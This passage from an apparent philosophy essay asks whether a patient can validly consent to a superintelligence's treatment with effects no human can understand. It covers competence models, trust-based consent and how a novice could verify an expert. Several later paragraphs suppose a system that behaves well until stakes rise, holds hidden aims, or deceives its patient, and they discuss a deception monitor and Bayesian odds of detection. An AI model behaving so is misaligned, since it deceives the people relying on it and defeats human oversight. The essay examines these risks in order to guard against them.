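which means that v must be more than about 0.63. Mara knows both probabilities but not v. To compare the treatments she doesn't need to understand the changes, or even to know v exactly, as long as something can tell her which side of 0.63 it falls on.

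The second kind of transformation is a bigger obstacle. As *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (2024) explains, a person whose preferences will change doesn't know which preferences to use when she decides. If the treatment changes what Mara values, v might be 0.4 by her present preferences and 0.9 by her later ones. An honest system could give her both numbers, but she still wouldn't know which one should guide her decision.

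Millum and Bromwich give a good example of why people can validly consent to an experience without knowing what it will be like. In their example, Ezra, who has never had sex, agrees to have it with his partner Daria. He doesn't know how it will feel, and it turns out to be less magical than films had led him to expect. His consent is plainly valid because he understood how and where their bodies would touch. Paul's argument is about whether a person can choose rationally, but people can validly consent to things they have no rational way of evaluating. Otherwise, few first-time parents could consent to fertility treatment.

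The reply shows that Mara doesn't have to know what the changes would feel like. But Ezra's ignorance is much more limited than hers. He knows what Daria is going to do, while Mara has no comparable description of what the treatment will do to her. He could also have asked almost any adult how good or bad sex tends to be.

### Risks beyond the reach of consent

Some philosophers think consent can't make certain risks permissible, however well the person understands them. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, imagine a study that gives each of ten volunteers a 50% chance of dying and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit to them could outweigh the deaths. Segal and Wendler still think the study would be wrong, even if the volunteers were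 competent and fully informed. They compare it to Russian roulette, where a person's consent doesn't make it permissible for someone else to spin the barrel and fire at them.

They offer two explanations. Their Interest Principle holds that consent can't make something permissible if people are better off without the power to consent to it. For example, people make mistakes, and hardly anyone would benefit from being able to authorize a game of Russian roulette. Their Respect Principle holds that consent can't make a harm permissible if treating someone as able to consent to it would be disrespectful to her.

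Neither principle rules out everything dangerous. Segal and Wendler would let healthy adults undergo kidney biopsies for research, which kill between 0.0125% and 0.3% of patients, partly because people are allowed to donate a kidney, which carries a roughly 0.03% to 0.06% risk of death. They admit that theory alone can't determine exactly where the limit lies.

Eyal and Steel deny that there is any absolute limit, and Shaw argues that competent adults have a right to take part in high-risk research. One can also fairly ask why people should lack a moral power just because they would be better off without it. Segal and Wendler's answer depends on the theory that people have the power to consent *because* having it is in their interests. Someone who thinks this power comes from autonomy can reject the Interest Principle, but still has to explain why nobody can consent to slavery.

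These limits don't clearly rule out Mara's treatment. Segal and Wendler are concerned with net risks, which are risks that exceed any benefit to the person who bears them. The new treatment makes Mara much less likely to die, so it has a net risk only if the changes are bad enough to outweigh that benefit. Doctors regularly perform dangerous operations on people who would probably die without them.

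The Interest Principle concerns kinds of action rather than individual treatments, so the question is whether people would be better off if they had the power to consent to large changes that no human can describe. This power would save many lives if honest and accurate systems proposed such changes only to people who were likely to benefit. But if less reliable systems also proposed them, people could consent to something terrible and would have difficulty noticing the mistake.

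Segal and Wendler hold that a person with the power to let someone impose a certain harm on her has the power to let anyone impose it. Mara's power to consent therefore couldn't depend on whether the system is trustworthy, unless the description of what she consents to included its trustworthiness. They leave open how specific such descriptions should be. If a description can't include who proposes the treatment, the case for letting Mara consent depends partly on how often people would use the same power to accept proposals from much worse systems.

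## Whether a far greater intelligence would make every human incompetent

An English court would probably find Mara competent, partly because no other adult could understand the changes either. Other adults are a natural standard while humans are the most intelligent beings. Once a superintelligence exists, someone could compare Mara with it instead, and she might then seem as unfit to run her own life as a small child does to her.

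### Wikler's question

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised an early version of this worry in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the usual term at the time for people with mild intellectual disabilities. Adults of average ability sometimes overrule people with these disabilities for their own good, for example by controlling their money, because people with these disabilities are worse at judging what will happen to them. But average adults are worse at this than gifted ones. If a gap in ability justifies average adults in overruling people with disabilities, why doesn't it also justify gifted people in overruling everyone else?

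The answer depends on what competence is. On a comparative model, a person is competent if her ability isn't too far below that of the cleverest, whereas on a threshold model she needs only enough ability for the task, however much more anyone else has. Wikler returned to both conceptions in *Cognitive Disability, Paternalism, and the Global Burden of Disease* (2010).

As before, let a be a person's ability to make some decision, and let b be the ability of the cleverest being around. On the comparative model, she is competent if and only if

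a ≥ kb

where k is some fraction. On the threshold model, she is competent if and only if

a ≥ T

where T depends only on the decision. Say that an average adult scores 60, the most gifted human scores 100, k is 0.5 and T is 50. The average adult is competent on both models. Then engineers switch on a system that scores 1,000. The comparative cut-off jumps from 50 to 500, and every human on Earth becomes incompetent, including the most gifted. On the threshold model nothing changes.

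This is a good reason to reject the comparative model, which implies that people could lose the right to choose what they eat because someone started a machine in another country, and regain it when the machine broke down. The existence of a better chooser doesn't make a person any worse at choosing. The comparison does matter to whether anyone else could choose better for her than she can for herself. There would be little point in appointing someone to decide for a man with dementia if everyone else had dementia too.

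The threshold model answers Wikler's question, since average adults have enough ability to decide for themselves and some people with intellectual disabilities don't. Extra ability makes no difference to simple decisions, such as whether to have a splinter removed, but it can improve harder ones. An oncologist might choose cancer treatments better than most of her patients would, and she still needs their consent. So the threshold model has to include the moral claim that a person with enough ability has the right to decide even when someone with more ability would decide better.

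It also seems suspiciously convenient that average adults have found a threshold that average adults can pass.

### When abler minds redesign the task

A less self-serving explanation is that people of average ability designed most of the tasks. Wikler contrasts life on a farm with life in a big city, where a mild intellectual disability is a much greater handicap. Leases and bank accounts are about as complicated as average adults can manage because average adults have to manage them. If much abler people designed them, the threshold could rise above what an average adult can do, even though her abilities hadn't changed.

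Wikler considers this possibility in a 2009 chapter on cognitive enhancement and civil liberties, which Bostrom and Savulescu summarize in *Human Enhancement Ethics*. He imagines a large population as far above normal intelligence as normal people are above those now considered mentally incompetent. Today, people who count as incompetent may lose the right to vote, to make some financial decisions, or even to move about freely. Wikler tentatively concludes that the enhanced population could justifiably restrict the remaining "normals" in the same way, and that, at least under certain circumstances, it might even have a duty to do so.

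*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) describes a similar argument about politics. Most people think that adults may set up democratic institutions that children can't take part in and that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might likewise have the right to set up institutions that ordinary humans can't understand. Douglas treats this as a possible harm of enhancement, because it would become permissible to exclude people whom it was previously wrong to exclude.

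Allen Buchanan, who defended the sliding scale with Brock, has argued that enhancement need not create beings with greater moral status. On his view, anyone who passes a certain threshold has the moral status of a person, and someone far above it is no more a person than someone just above it. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggests that the prospect of enhancement can help explain why people have an inviolable moral status but makes some puzzles about status worse.

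Buchanan's point is plausible, but it protects Mara less than it may seem to. A woman with severe dementia can have the same moral status as her doctor and still have other people make decisions for her. According to Bostrom and Savulescu, Wikler separates the false claim that all people are equally able from the claim that all *competent* people should have the same civic status. The second claim could be true even if no ordinary human were competent.

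A better reply is that whoever makes a task harder is partly responsible for those who can no longer do it. Suppose the superintelligence could have designed a treatment that 85 in 100 patients survive and whose effects Mara could understand, but it looked only for the best odds of survival and found the treatment with indescribable changes. Mara would then be unable to understand her options partly because of which ones the system chose to develop. It would be very odd if the system gained power over her by offering her something she couldn't understand.

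### Decisions no human could understand

On the threshold model, everyone is incompetent to make a decision only if it requires an ability that no human has. Yampolskiy gives two arguments that advanced AI will make decisions whose explanations no human can understand.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. If it reports all 100 facts and the weight it gave to each, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and could have changed the result. He calls a decision unexplainable when no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

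He supports this with a result about compressing data. A computer can store any decision, along with the model and data that produced it, as a string of ones and zeros, and a useful explanation has to be simpler than that full record. But no method can shorten every string without losing information. There are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter ones (four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string), so at least two of the eight would share a shorter version, and nobody could tell which of them it stood for. In general, there are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of any given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

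The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't establish much about consent. It shows that some possible decisions have no shorter description, but not that any particular decision is one of them. Length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A compressed file of a novel is shorter than the novel but unreadable, while a physics textbook is much longer than the equations it explains but easier to follow. Patients have also never needed an account of every detail of their treatment in order to consent to it.

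Yampolskiy's second argument is that some concepts are too difficult for any human to understand. Universities select students by test scores because some subjects demand more ability than others, and adults tell a five-year-old that babies come from a seed and an egg because the child couldn't follow the full explanation. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult is at least as large as the gap between an adult and that child. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. He adds that the threshold may be much lower because human memory and attention are limited.

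The figure of 250 shouldn't be taken seriously, because IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how hard a concept is. People working together, with tools and over decades, also come to understand things that none of them could have understood alone. Still, it would be surprising if human brains could grasp everything that matters to humans. A dog can't understand a vaccination, though it matters a great deal to the dog. This analogy makes premise 3 of the argument about Mara plausible as a prediction, but we can't infer from it how often such cases would come up.

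Whether a far greater intelligence would make every human incompetent may depend partly on what people ask for. Yampolskiy notes that an AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but he discourages this because the decisions would be worse. In medicine, that loss might sometimes be worth accepting. If Mara could choose between an understandable treatment that 85 in 100 patients survive and an incomprehensible one that 95 survive, she might reasonably accept a survival chance ten percentage points lower to know what would happen to her.

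### Comparable minds

Rost argues that the gap in intelligence would also undermine the theories people use to decide who may govern them. These theories assume what he calls cognitive comparability, meaning that people and those who govern them have roughly similar minds. Nobody had to state this assumption because it had always been true.

He finds it in three requirements: legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination. John Rawls's account of legitimacy requires governments to be able to justify their power with reasons that citizens can follow. Accountability requires officials to explain themselves to a body that can judge the explanation and impose sanctions. For Philip Pettit, people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, so even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who cannot effectively contest what he does.

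In human institutions, one of these safeguards can make up for another. A central bank may reveal little about how it reached a decision, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. Rost thinks that with a superintelligence the safeguards would weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to judge how well the system is doing. He thinks better tools for interpreting AI might repair some failures of accountability, but that legitimacy and non-domination would need new theory if the reasoning is truly incomprehensible.

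An obvious objection is that this result is circular. Rost takes his requirements from democratic and republican theory, which already demands reasons that citizens can understand, so a being defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail. Rost replies that the requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, whereas a rigged framework would have failed them all. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, while emergency powers strain the requirement that people be able to correct those in power. He also states the assumption openly and asks whether each failure reveals a problem with the superintelligence or a limitation of the theory.

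The first reply doesn't really answer the objection, because a test can sort human institutions well and still be certain to fail anything humans can't understand. The second is better, but it still allows someone who judges governments purely by results to reject the framework. Rost answers that even this person would need an independent way to tell good results from bad ones, and the system might be the only one able to determine whether a given measure captures what people care about.

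His argument is about government, but Mara's safeguards seem to have the same weakness. She can ask her doctor to explain a treatment, get a second opinion, or sue if something goes wrong. Normally a careless doctor has to get past all three. With the new treatment, her doctor, the second doctor and the court's expert witnesses would all be unable to assess the changes, so having all three safeguards would be little better than having one.

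Humans' inability to understand the consequences gives a reason to doubt the superintelligence's right to rule them. It doesn't show that humans are incompetent, although it was offered as evidence that they couldn't rule themselves.

### Incompetent for how many decisions?

Even if some decisions are beyond every human, people could still make the rest. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, explain why by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A golfer in his office has the general ability to play golf, but not the specific ability, because there is no course there. Similarly, a patient may be unable to make a decision because it is too hard for her, or because she is exhausted and rushed, which rest and time would fix. This decision is too hard for Mara, since no amount of rest would give her the concepts she lacks, but she is as able as ever to choose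 a job or a house.

A person who is incompetent to make one decision may still be competent to make a more serious one. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, imagine a young woman with mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She can decide whether to have surgery, because she understands that it will probably save her life. But she can't make the less serious decision of whether to have another X-ray, because she can't weigh the small chance that it would reveal a misdiagnosis against its cost and the slight extra risk of cancer.

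*Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticizes the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that laws on limited competence and limited guardianship can give people with intellectual disabilities more freedom without removing protection they need. By the same reasoning, if Mara is incompetent to decide about indescribable changes, that is at most a reason to appoint someone to decide about those changes for her.

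The reply is less reassuring if incomprehensible options become common. Suppose superintelligent systems design most medicines, mortgages and employment contracts, and most of these have important effects that nobody can understand. Premise 2 would then make most adults incompetent to make many of the decisions they face. That conflicts with the requirement that a theory of competence count most adults as competent most of the time, so we would have to give up either the premise or the requirement. A defender of premise 2 could say that people adopted the requirement in a simpler world, where most adults could understand most of their choices.

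It seems better to give up premise 2, because tests of competence are meant to separate people who need someone else to decide from people who could do it for them, and a test that every adult fails can't do this. A test can do this if its results are like those in a meta-analysis that Fogal and Schwan cite, where 2.8% of healthy elderly adults lacked capacity, compared with 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents.

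### Getting rid of the gate

Competence might also be the wrong thing to ask about. Fogal and Schwan want to stop using it as a yes-or-no test. They describe two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, who have a history of moderate paranoia and mania and refuse to have an infected toe amputated. They are equally able to decide, and their decisions are equally complex. But Hansel has other illnesses, and another episode of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat sepsis in Gretel.

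Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. A risk-relative standard can give this result by counting only Hansel as incompetent. But his refusal is just as autonomous as hers, so calling him incompetent hides the real reason for overruling him, which is that saving his life outweighs respecting his choice. They would prefer doctors to state that reason openly.

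One proposal is to measure how autonomous a patient's decision is on a scale, then weigh that openly against her well-being, her values, the harms of treatment and fairness. Den Hartogh (2016), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, also questions the standard picture. He observes that in theory assessors look at a person's abilities without considering what she is about to decide, but in practice their standard normally varies with risk.

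The advantage for Mara is that nobody would have to declare her incompetent. Her decision would score badly on understanding the changes and well on almost everything else, and her doctors would give it whatever weight it deserved. But to decide whether to overrule her, they would also have to know how the changes would affect her well-being, and only the system could tell them. If the benefit of overruling someone grows with what a superintelligence can do, it will eventually outweigh any fixed reason to respect that person's choice.

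Fogal and Schwan leave open that there could be a level of autonomy, which most adults can reach, above which a patient gets to decide regardless of what else is at stake. That would protect Mara if the level were based on her general abilities. If it were based on her grasp of this particular treatment, she might fall short, along with everybody else. Either way, it would bring back a gate for most adults.

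Doctors probably do sometimes use findings of incompetence to disguise paternalism. But a competence threshold also keeps competent people's choices from being weighed against their welfare, and they would need this protection most when dealing with an intelligence that nearly always knows better than they do.

### If nobody is competent

Suppose the argument about Mara is right after all, and no human is competent to decide about the new treatment. Her signature then releases nobody from any obligation. But the decision doesn't necessarily pass to the superintelligence just because it is the only candidate left.

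But people who can't waive a right still have it. Bromwich and Millum point out that a toddler has a right against bodily harm even though she can't give anyone permission to infringe it. If every adult were in the toddler's position, they would still have a right not to have their bodies altered, and the system would be no freer to treat them than before.

Parents usually decide for toddlers, even when someone else knows more. A pediatrician who lives next door may know far more about fevers than the parents do, but she can't order treatment for their child. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* likewise separates the question of who should act for people who can't act for themselves from the question of whether they are competent, and argues that parents, professionals and legal advocates should share the role.

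David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." Rost applies it to COMPAS, the program that Wisconsin judges used in sentencing. Even if COMPAS had predicted reoffending better than the judges did, its accuracy wouldn't have given it the right to decide who lost their liberty. The court allowed its predictions to inform sentences but not determine them. Rost doubts that this distinction would last if the gap in ability were much larger, because judges can treat a prediction as advice only while they can form their own view. Doctors who could never assess a system's advice might end up always following it, and the system would then have authority that no one had given it.

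Wikler's tentative yes is harder to dismiss as a fallacy, because he thinks the more intelligent population might have a duty to help. Sometimes being able to help is enough to justify interfering. A stranger may pull a child out of the road, and doctors treat unconscious patients without waiting for permission. If the system can save Mara and nobody is competent to authorize it, perhaps it may act without permission.

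This is the best argument for letting the system decide, but it applies the idea of a rescue to a very different case. Mara, unlike the unconscious patient, can say what she wants. In ordinary practice, as Fogal and Schwan describe it, doctors are supposed to promote patients' well-being in a way that fits their preferences and values, even when patients can't make their own decisions. If Mara would rather take her chances with the standard treatment than become something she can't imagine, a rescuer would have to take that into account.

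Bromwich and Millum offer a way to deny that her signature is worthless. They think competence combines two rights that most writers fail to distinguish. One is the power to waive a right by consenting, which requires only the capacity to value things. The other is a claim against paternalistic interference, which requires the greater abilities needed to be responsible for one's decisions. They discuss Donna Rayhons, an American woman with severe dementia who was still visibly happy when her husband visited her nursing home. In their view, if she still valued their relationship, she could validly consent to sex with him. But if she was no longer responsible for her actions, her caregivers still had to consider whether sex with him was good for her.

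On this view, the arrival of a superintelligence wouldn't affect Mara's power to consent, because she would still value her life and relationships as much as she did before. She would also be no less responsible for ordinary decisions. Someone might argue that she can't be responsible for choosing changes she can't understand. If so, she would be in Donna's position for this one decision. She could consent, but she would have no claim against others interfering for her own good. Even then, Donna's caregivers had to judge whether the relationship was good for her because they were responsible for her care, and a system wouldn't acquire that responsibility for Mara just by being more intelligent.

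People could give a system that role, as courts give it to guardians. Rost considers theories on which authority comes from a duty to act in people's interests. These theories allow authority that people didn't choose, as long as people can end the arrangement and judge how well it is going. A child's guardian, for example, answers to adults who can tell whether the child is thriving. If every human were incompetent to judge what the system did to Mara, nobody could supervise it.

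## Consenting on trust instead of understanding

Most patients can't follow their surgeon's reasoning and agree to operations because they trust the surgeon. Perhaps Mara could also consent on trust, even though nobody could supervise a superintelligence by following its reasoning.

Trust would help Mara only if the system told her something she could act on. Suppose it tells her that, by her current values, the new treatment would be better for her than the standard one, even counting the changes it would cause. She can understand this but can't check it. Until now, she has also had a guarantee that the system is honest and accurate. Suppose she no longer has that guarantee and must decide whether to believe the system.

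### Believing what one cannot check

Epistemic dependence is relying on someone else's knowledge for a belief whose grounds one can't check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is often rational. On his account, a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a belief, though the layperson may lack the training to collect the expert's evidence or even the ability to understand it. Hardwig believes that relativity physics is correct, but he struggled with freshman calculus and suspects that he could never grasp the evidence. If beliefs like this were irrational, he says, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

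*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes Hardwig's further claim that B has no evidence for the belief itself. Both views allow that B needs a good reason to trust A. Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In physics, the chain ends with people who can check each other's work. Mara's chain would end with the system, and no human could check its evidence about the changes.

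Hardwig also thinks a layperson can't rationally refuse to defer to someone he accepts as an expert. This is a claim about belief, so Mara could believe everything the system tells her and still refuse the treatment. The system would still need her permission, and the question is whether permission based on trust is good enough.

### Trust in place of information

Some people already give this kind of permission. *All you Need is Trust?*, a study of genomic research in the Colombo district of Sri Lanka, describes participants who seem to have consented while knowing that they didn't fully understand the research. Others were wrong about how they would benefit. Mara is more like the participants who knew they didn't fully understand.

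*Is consent based on trust morally inferior to consent based on information?* (Kongsholm and Kappel, 2017) compares the two kinds of consent on four values: autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation. It concludes that consent based on trust protects and promotes them at least as well as consent based on information.

Consenting on trust seems compatible with autonomy. A woman who chooses a surgeon on a friend's advice and never reads the leaflet is still running her own life. It also seems compatible with voluntariness, because a person can trust a doctor without being pressured to.

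Manipulation is more of a problem for Mara than for a research participant. The participant could read the information sheet, and an ethics committee has usually read it already, so a researcher who lies risks getting caught. Nobody can check what a superintelligence tells Mara in this way. It might also be very good at making people trust it, so her trust would be poor evidence that it is trustworthy.

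Whether people exploit trust depends on their motives. Segerdahl, in *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, agrees that consent based on trust need not be inferior, but sees trust and information as two dimensions of a single consent. Researchers who explain why they can't yet say how they will use donated samples give people both information and a reason to trust them. In a comment on Segerdahl's post, the physician Matthew Cote objects that patients trust doctors to act in their interests, while researchers also need participants to finish their studies. The company that built the system may also need patients, even though Mara isn't joining a study.

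According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, trust comes with the condition that the trusted party's relevant actions and motives could be made transparent to the person who trusts them. The treatment's effects can't be made fully transparent to Mara, but she might still learn the system's motives. It could have a simple aim, such as keeping her alive and well, and pursue it by means she can't follow.

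### Trustworthiness as information

In *Trustworthiness as information*, Robert K. Martin (2023) accepts that valid consent requires understanding but argues that information about someone's trustworthiness can satisfy this requirement. He compares consent with delegation, which also changes what people are morally permitted to do. Someone might let a friend sell her house without knowing how the friend will do it, because she knows the friend is honest and good at selling houses. Martin thinks that if trust can be enough for delegation, it can be enough for consent.

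If he is right, Mara could validly consent without understanding the changes, so premise 1 is false. But she would need to know that the system was trustworthy. A patient who trusts a charming quack doesn't know that the quack is trustworthy, but only falsely believes it.

The argument from delegation in *Trustworthiness as information* is less convincing when the person can't take the decision back. A homeowner can dismiss her friend if the offers look too low, but Mara can't reverse the treatment and may not be able to tell whether it went badly.

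Dougherty describes a refugee who shares no language with her medic. *Contentment is not consent* uses the case to argue that no amount of goodwill makes consent valid in these conditions, so anyone who intervenes must appeal openly to the patient's interests. On Martin's view, her thumbs-up might be valid consent if she had good reason to trust the medic. But the right choice depends on how she weighs a risk of paralysis against a smaller risk of death or the certain loss of a foot, which the medic doesn't know. She could be sure that the medic was skilled and kind without knowing whether the medic would choose as she would.

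Mara would therefore need to know that the system understood both her disease and her values. It might understand her values better than any doctor could, but she would need evidence of that too.

### Deserving trust and winning it

Some bioethicists defend informed consent as a way of protecting public trust in medicine. Eyal, in *Using informed consent to save trust*, argues that this can't fully explain the requirement. He imagines a nurse who could secretly give a sleeping patient a beneficial drug that the patient has refused. Public trust would probably survive because nobody outside the medical team would find out, but giving the drug would still violate the patient's consent rights. Eyal also argues that trust doesn't explain why many people with paranoid schizophrenia lack some consent rights, since they may be especially distrustful. They lack those rights because they lack competence.

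Eyal criticizes a justification for consent rules, not patients who consent because they trust someone. But his example of the nurse shows why winning everyone's trust wouldn't be enough for a superintelligence. If consent rules existed only to maintain trust, a system that everybody trusted would already fulfill their purpose, whatever it did to people.

Onora O'Neill recommends placing trust intelligently, which means trusting people who deserve it, in the matters where they deserve it, and refusing to trust those who don't. Eyal objects that making doctors more trustworthy may not make patients trust them more. This is a serious problem for a health service that needs people to come in for vaccinations, but Mara has to work out whether trust is justified.

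Burgess (2025) similarly concludes in *Reconstituting informed consent to be relational* that valid consent doesn't require full comprehension, but that nobody can assess its validity without verifying that the institutions and professionals involved are as trustworthy as they appear. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes Pickering's proposal for trust-based consent to AI, which treats trust as a constant negotiation in which the trusted party keeps displaying signs of trustworthiness. This would give Mara more to look at, but a system might display those signs well without deserving her trust.

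Eyal suggests that patients may not need to understand every risk to have grounds for trust, as long as they could easily get a full account. Doctors who know that a patient might check have a reason not to abuse her trust. Mara could ask for an audit too, but no human auditor could assess the changes.

### How a novice could judge a superintelligence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks people do use such evidence, but would need expertise they lack to settle a real dispute with it.

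A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no replies. Goldman treats this as a sign of superior expertise, though not a conclusive one. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater can outperform a real expert. A superintelligence could probably beat any human critic whether it was right or wrong, so Mara could learn almost nothing from its winning the argument.

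No human expert can give Mara a second opinion on the changes, but other AI systems might, either as judges or as opponents in a debate. Goldman shows that agreement between experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the first system endorses 90% of good treatments and 10% of bad ones. A good treatment is therefore nine times as likely as a bad one to be endorsed, so if Mara started at even odds, an endorsement should make her 90% confident that the treatment is good. If a second system is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its endorsement multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, and she should be almost 99% confident.

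But the second system may have learned from the same data and agree with the first 95% of the time, whether the treatment is good or bad. The odds then stay at 9 to 1, and adding a thousand such systems wouldn't change them. Levy points out that judging whether experts are independent enough takes detailed knowledge of their field. Two companies' systems might share a flaw that nobody at either company could recognize.

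Credentials depend on examiners who know the subject. A regulator could test the system on problems humans can solve, but good results wouldn't show that it was reliable on problems humans can't solve. Goldman says people can reasonably trust an expert's trainees too, so a trusted system might vouch for a more capable one it had trained. Mara would then have to trust the first system to judge one more intelligent than itself.

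Interests are sometimes easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Mara could find out who profits from her treatment, but it would be much harder to find out whether training had given the system aims of its own. People also have far less experience with how such aims distort advice than with how money does.

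Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a prediction that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone standing in the right place can see whether it happens. If the system predicts that 95 in 100 patients will survive, people can check the prediction by counting the survivors.

Levy thinks even this evidence has limits. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, Mara could learn that the system's patients survived and still not know whether the changes were good for them, or whether a treatment without those changes would have worked as well.

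Levy concludes that people use these criteria mainly to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. His argument concerns persistent disputes, and he accepts that track records sometimes settle simpler questions. His argument therefore gives Mara little reason to doubt a well-documented survival rate, but strong reason to doubt that she could verify the system's judgment of the changes.

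### How many successes would be enough?

Suppose a treatment has the same probability p of failing each time, and that failures are independent. The chance of n treatments without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, observers need enough successes that a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance if the rate were that high:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np must be at least about 3, and after n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A patient who would tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of the trials fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

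Mara might accept a much higher rate, because the standard treatment is so dangerous. As before, give death a value of 0 and survival as she is now a value of 1. Suppose the changes make no difference to the value of her life unless the treatment "fails", in which case she survives but her life is no better than death. The new treatment is better when

0.95(1 − p) > 0.60

so p must be below about 0.37. By the exact formula, seven survivors without a failure would be enough.

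But if a failure could have a value of −1,000, p would have to be below about 1 in 2,700, and she would need roughly 8,100 survivors with no failures among them. The track record she needs depends on how bad a failure could be, which she can learn only from the system.

These calculations also require comparable cases, which rare, high-stakes actions don't provide. A procedure performed ten times a year would take 3,000 years to reach 30,000 trials. If the system designs a new treatment for each patient, it isn't clear that earlier patients count as comparable cases. Adding thousands of the system's minor recommendations wouldn't help, because a system that behaved well until the stakes were high enough would have the same record on them as an honest one.

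The trials may not be independent either. If one flaw in the system's design harms every patient ten years later, last year's 30,000 successes are more like a single trial that hasn't finished. Failures also can't be counted unless someone recognizes them. Doctors can count deaths, but they can't examine patients for a harm they have no concept of.

Even a perfect record would come too late for the patients who created it. The first of them would have to consent without one.

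### Authority that Mara cannot verify

Suppose Mara decides to let the system's recommendation replace her own weighing of the options. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks when subjecting one's will to someone else's can be justified. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate because it serves the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's two main conditions for legitimacy. People must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Acting well on those reasons must also be more important, in the matter at hand, than deciding for oneself.

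Raz writes about authorities that impose duties, whereas Mara's system only makes an offer. But *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes a passage in which Raz compares following an authority with following advice. Raz says people remain self-reliant in both cases because they use their own judgment to decide whom to follow. This may be the best reason to regard consent based on trust as autonomous, since Mara would still be using her judgment, but about the system instead of the changes.

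The system might well meet the first condition. The second is more doubtful, because some decisions are worth making oneself even if someone else would make them better. Many people would rather choose their own spouse than accept a more reliable matchmaker's choice, and the decision whether to become a very different person seems at least as personal.

Raz adds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, since "to exist authorities must be knowable." For Mara this leads to a regress. She wants to rely on the system because she can't judge the changes. To know that relying on it serves her reasons, she has to know that it judges them well. She could use a measure of its judgment, but she would have to know that the measure was good, which takes some of the ability she lacks. Another expert could assess the measure for her, but only if she had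 grounds to trust that expert.

Placani doubts that people can satisfy Raz's requirement even with ordinary authorities. She argues that their evidence may justify only acting *as if* an authority were legitimate, and that they may be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves. Kirby finds other passages in Raz that seem not to require any belief in the authority's legitimacy. Without that requirement, the system could have authority over Mara even if she had no way of knowing it, which sounds more like rule by experts than consent. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's related objection that Raz's first condition fails to rule out rational and expert dictators.

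Trust in experts can be rational despite the regress, because patients can rely on chains of experts and institutions they already have reason to trust. But trust in a superintelligence can have a similar basis only if the chain reaches something people can check without the system's abilities.

### Proof without understanding

In mathematics, people can sometimes trust a result without understanding its proof. Suppose an AI disproves a famous conjecture with a proof that hardly anyone can follow. Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules, accepts it.

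Someone who couldn't follow the disproof can still be confident that the conjecture is false. She doesn't need to trust the AI that found the disproof, because Lean would reject an invalid step whether or not the AI was honest. She still has to trust Lean, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but people can do both without understanding the proof.

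Mara can't get this kind of assurance about her whole treatment. Lean can check a claim only if someone has stated it formally, and nobody has a formal definition of what would be good for her. A proof about her body would also have to start from a mathematical model, and no proof can guarantee that the model matches her actual body. The system could usefully prove that the software in her infusion pump never orders more than a certain dose. But if it proved a theorem about the indescribable changes, no human could explain what that meant for her.

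### Looking inside the system

Mara's doctors could also look inside the system for evidence of its motives. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, and they have made some progress, but not enough to certify that a system is trustworthy.

Interpretability tools probably couldn't show Mara what the changes are. But humans can understand an intention to deceive her, so a tool that monitored the system's internal activity might detect one even if the rest of the system's reasoning was incomprehensible.

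Suppose Mara's doctors think there is a 10% chance that the system is deceiving her. They have a monitor that catches 90% of deceptive systems and never flags an honest one. If it stays silent, the chance of deception falls to about 1.1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

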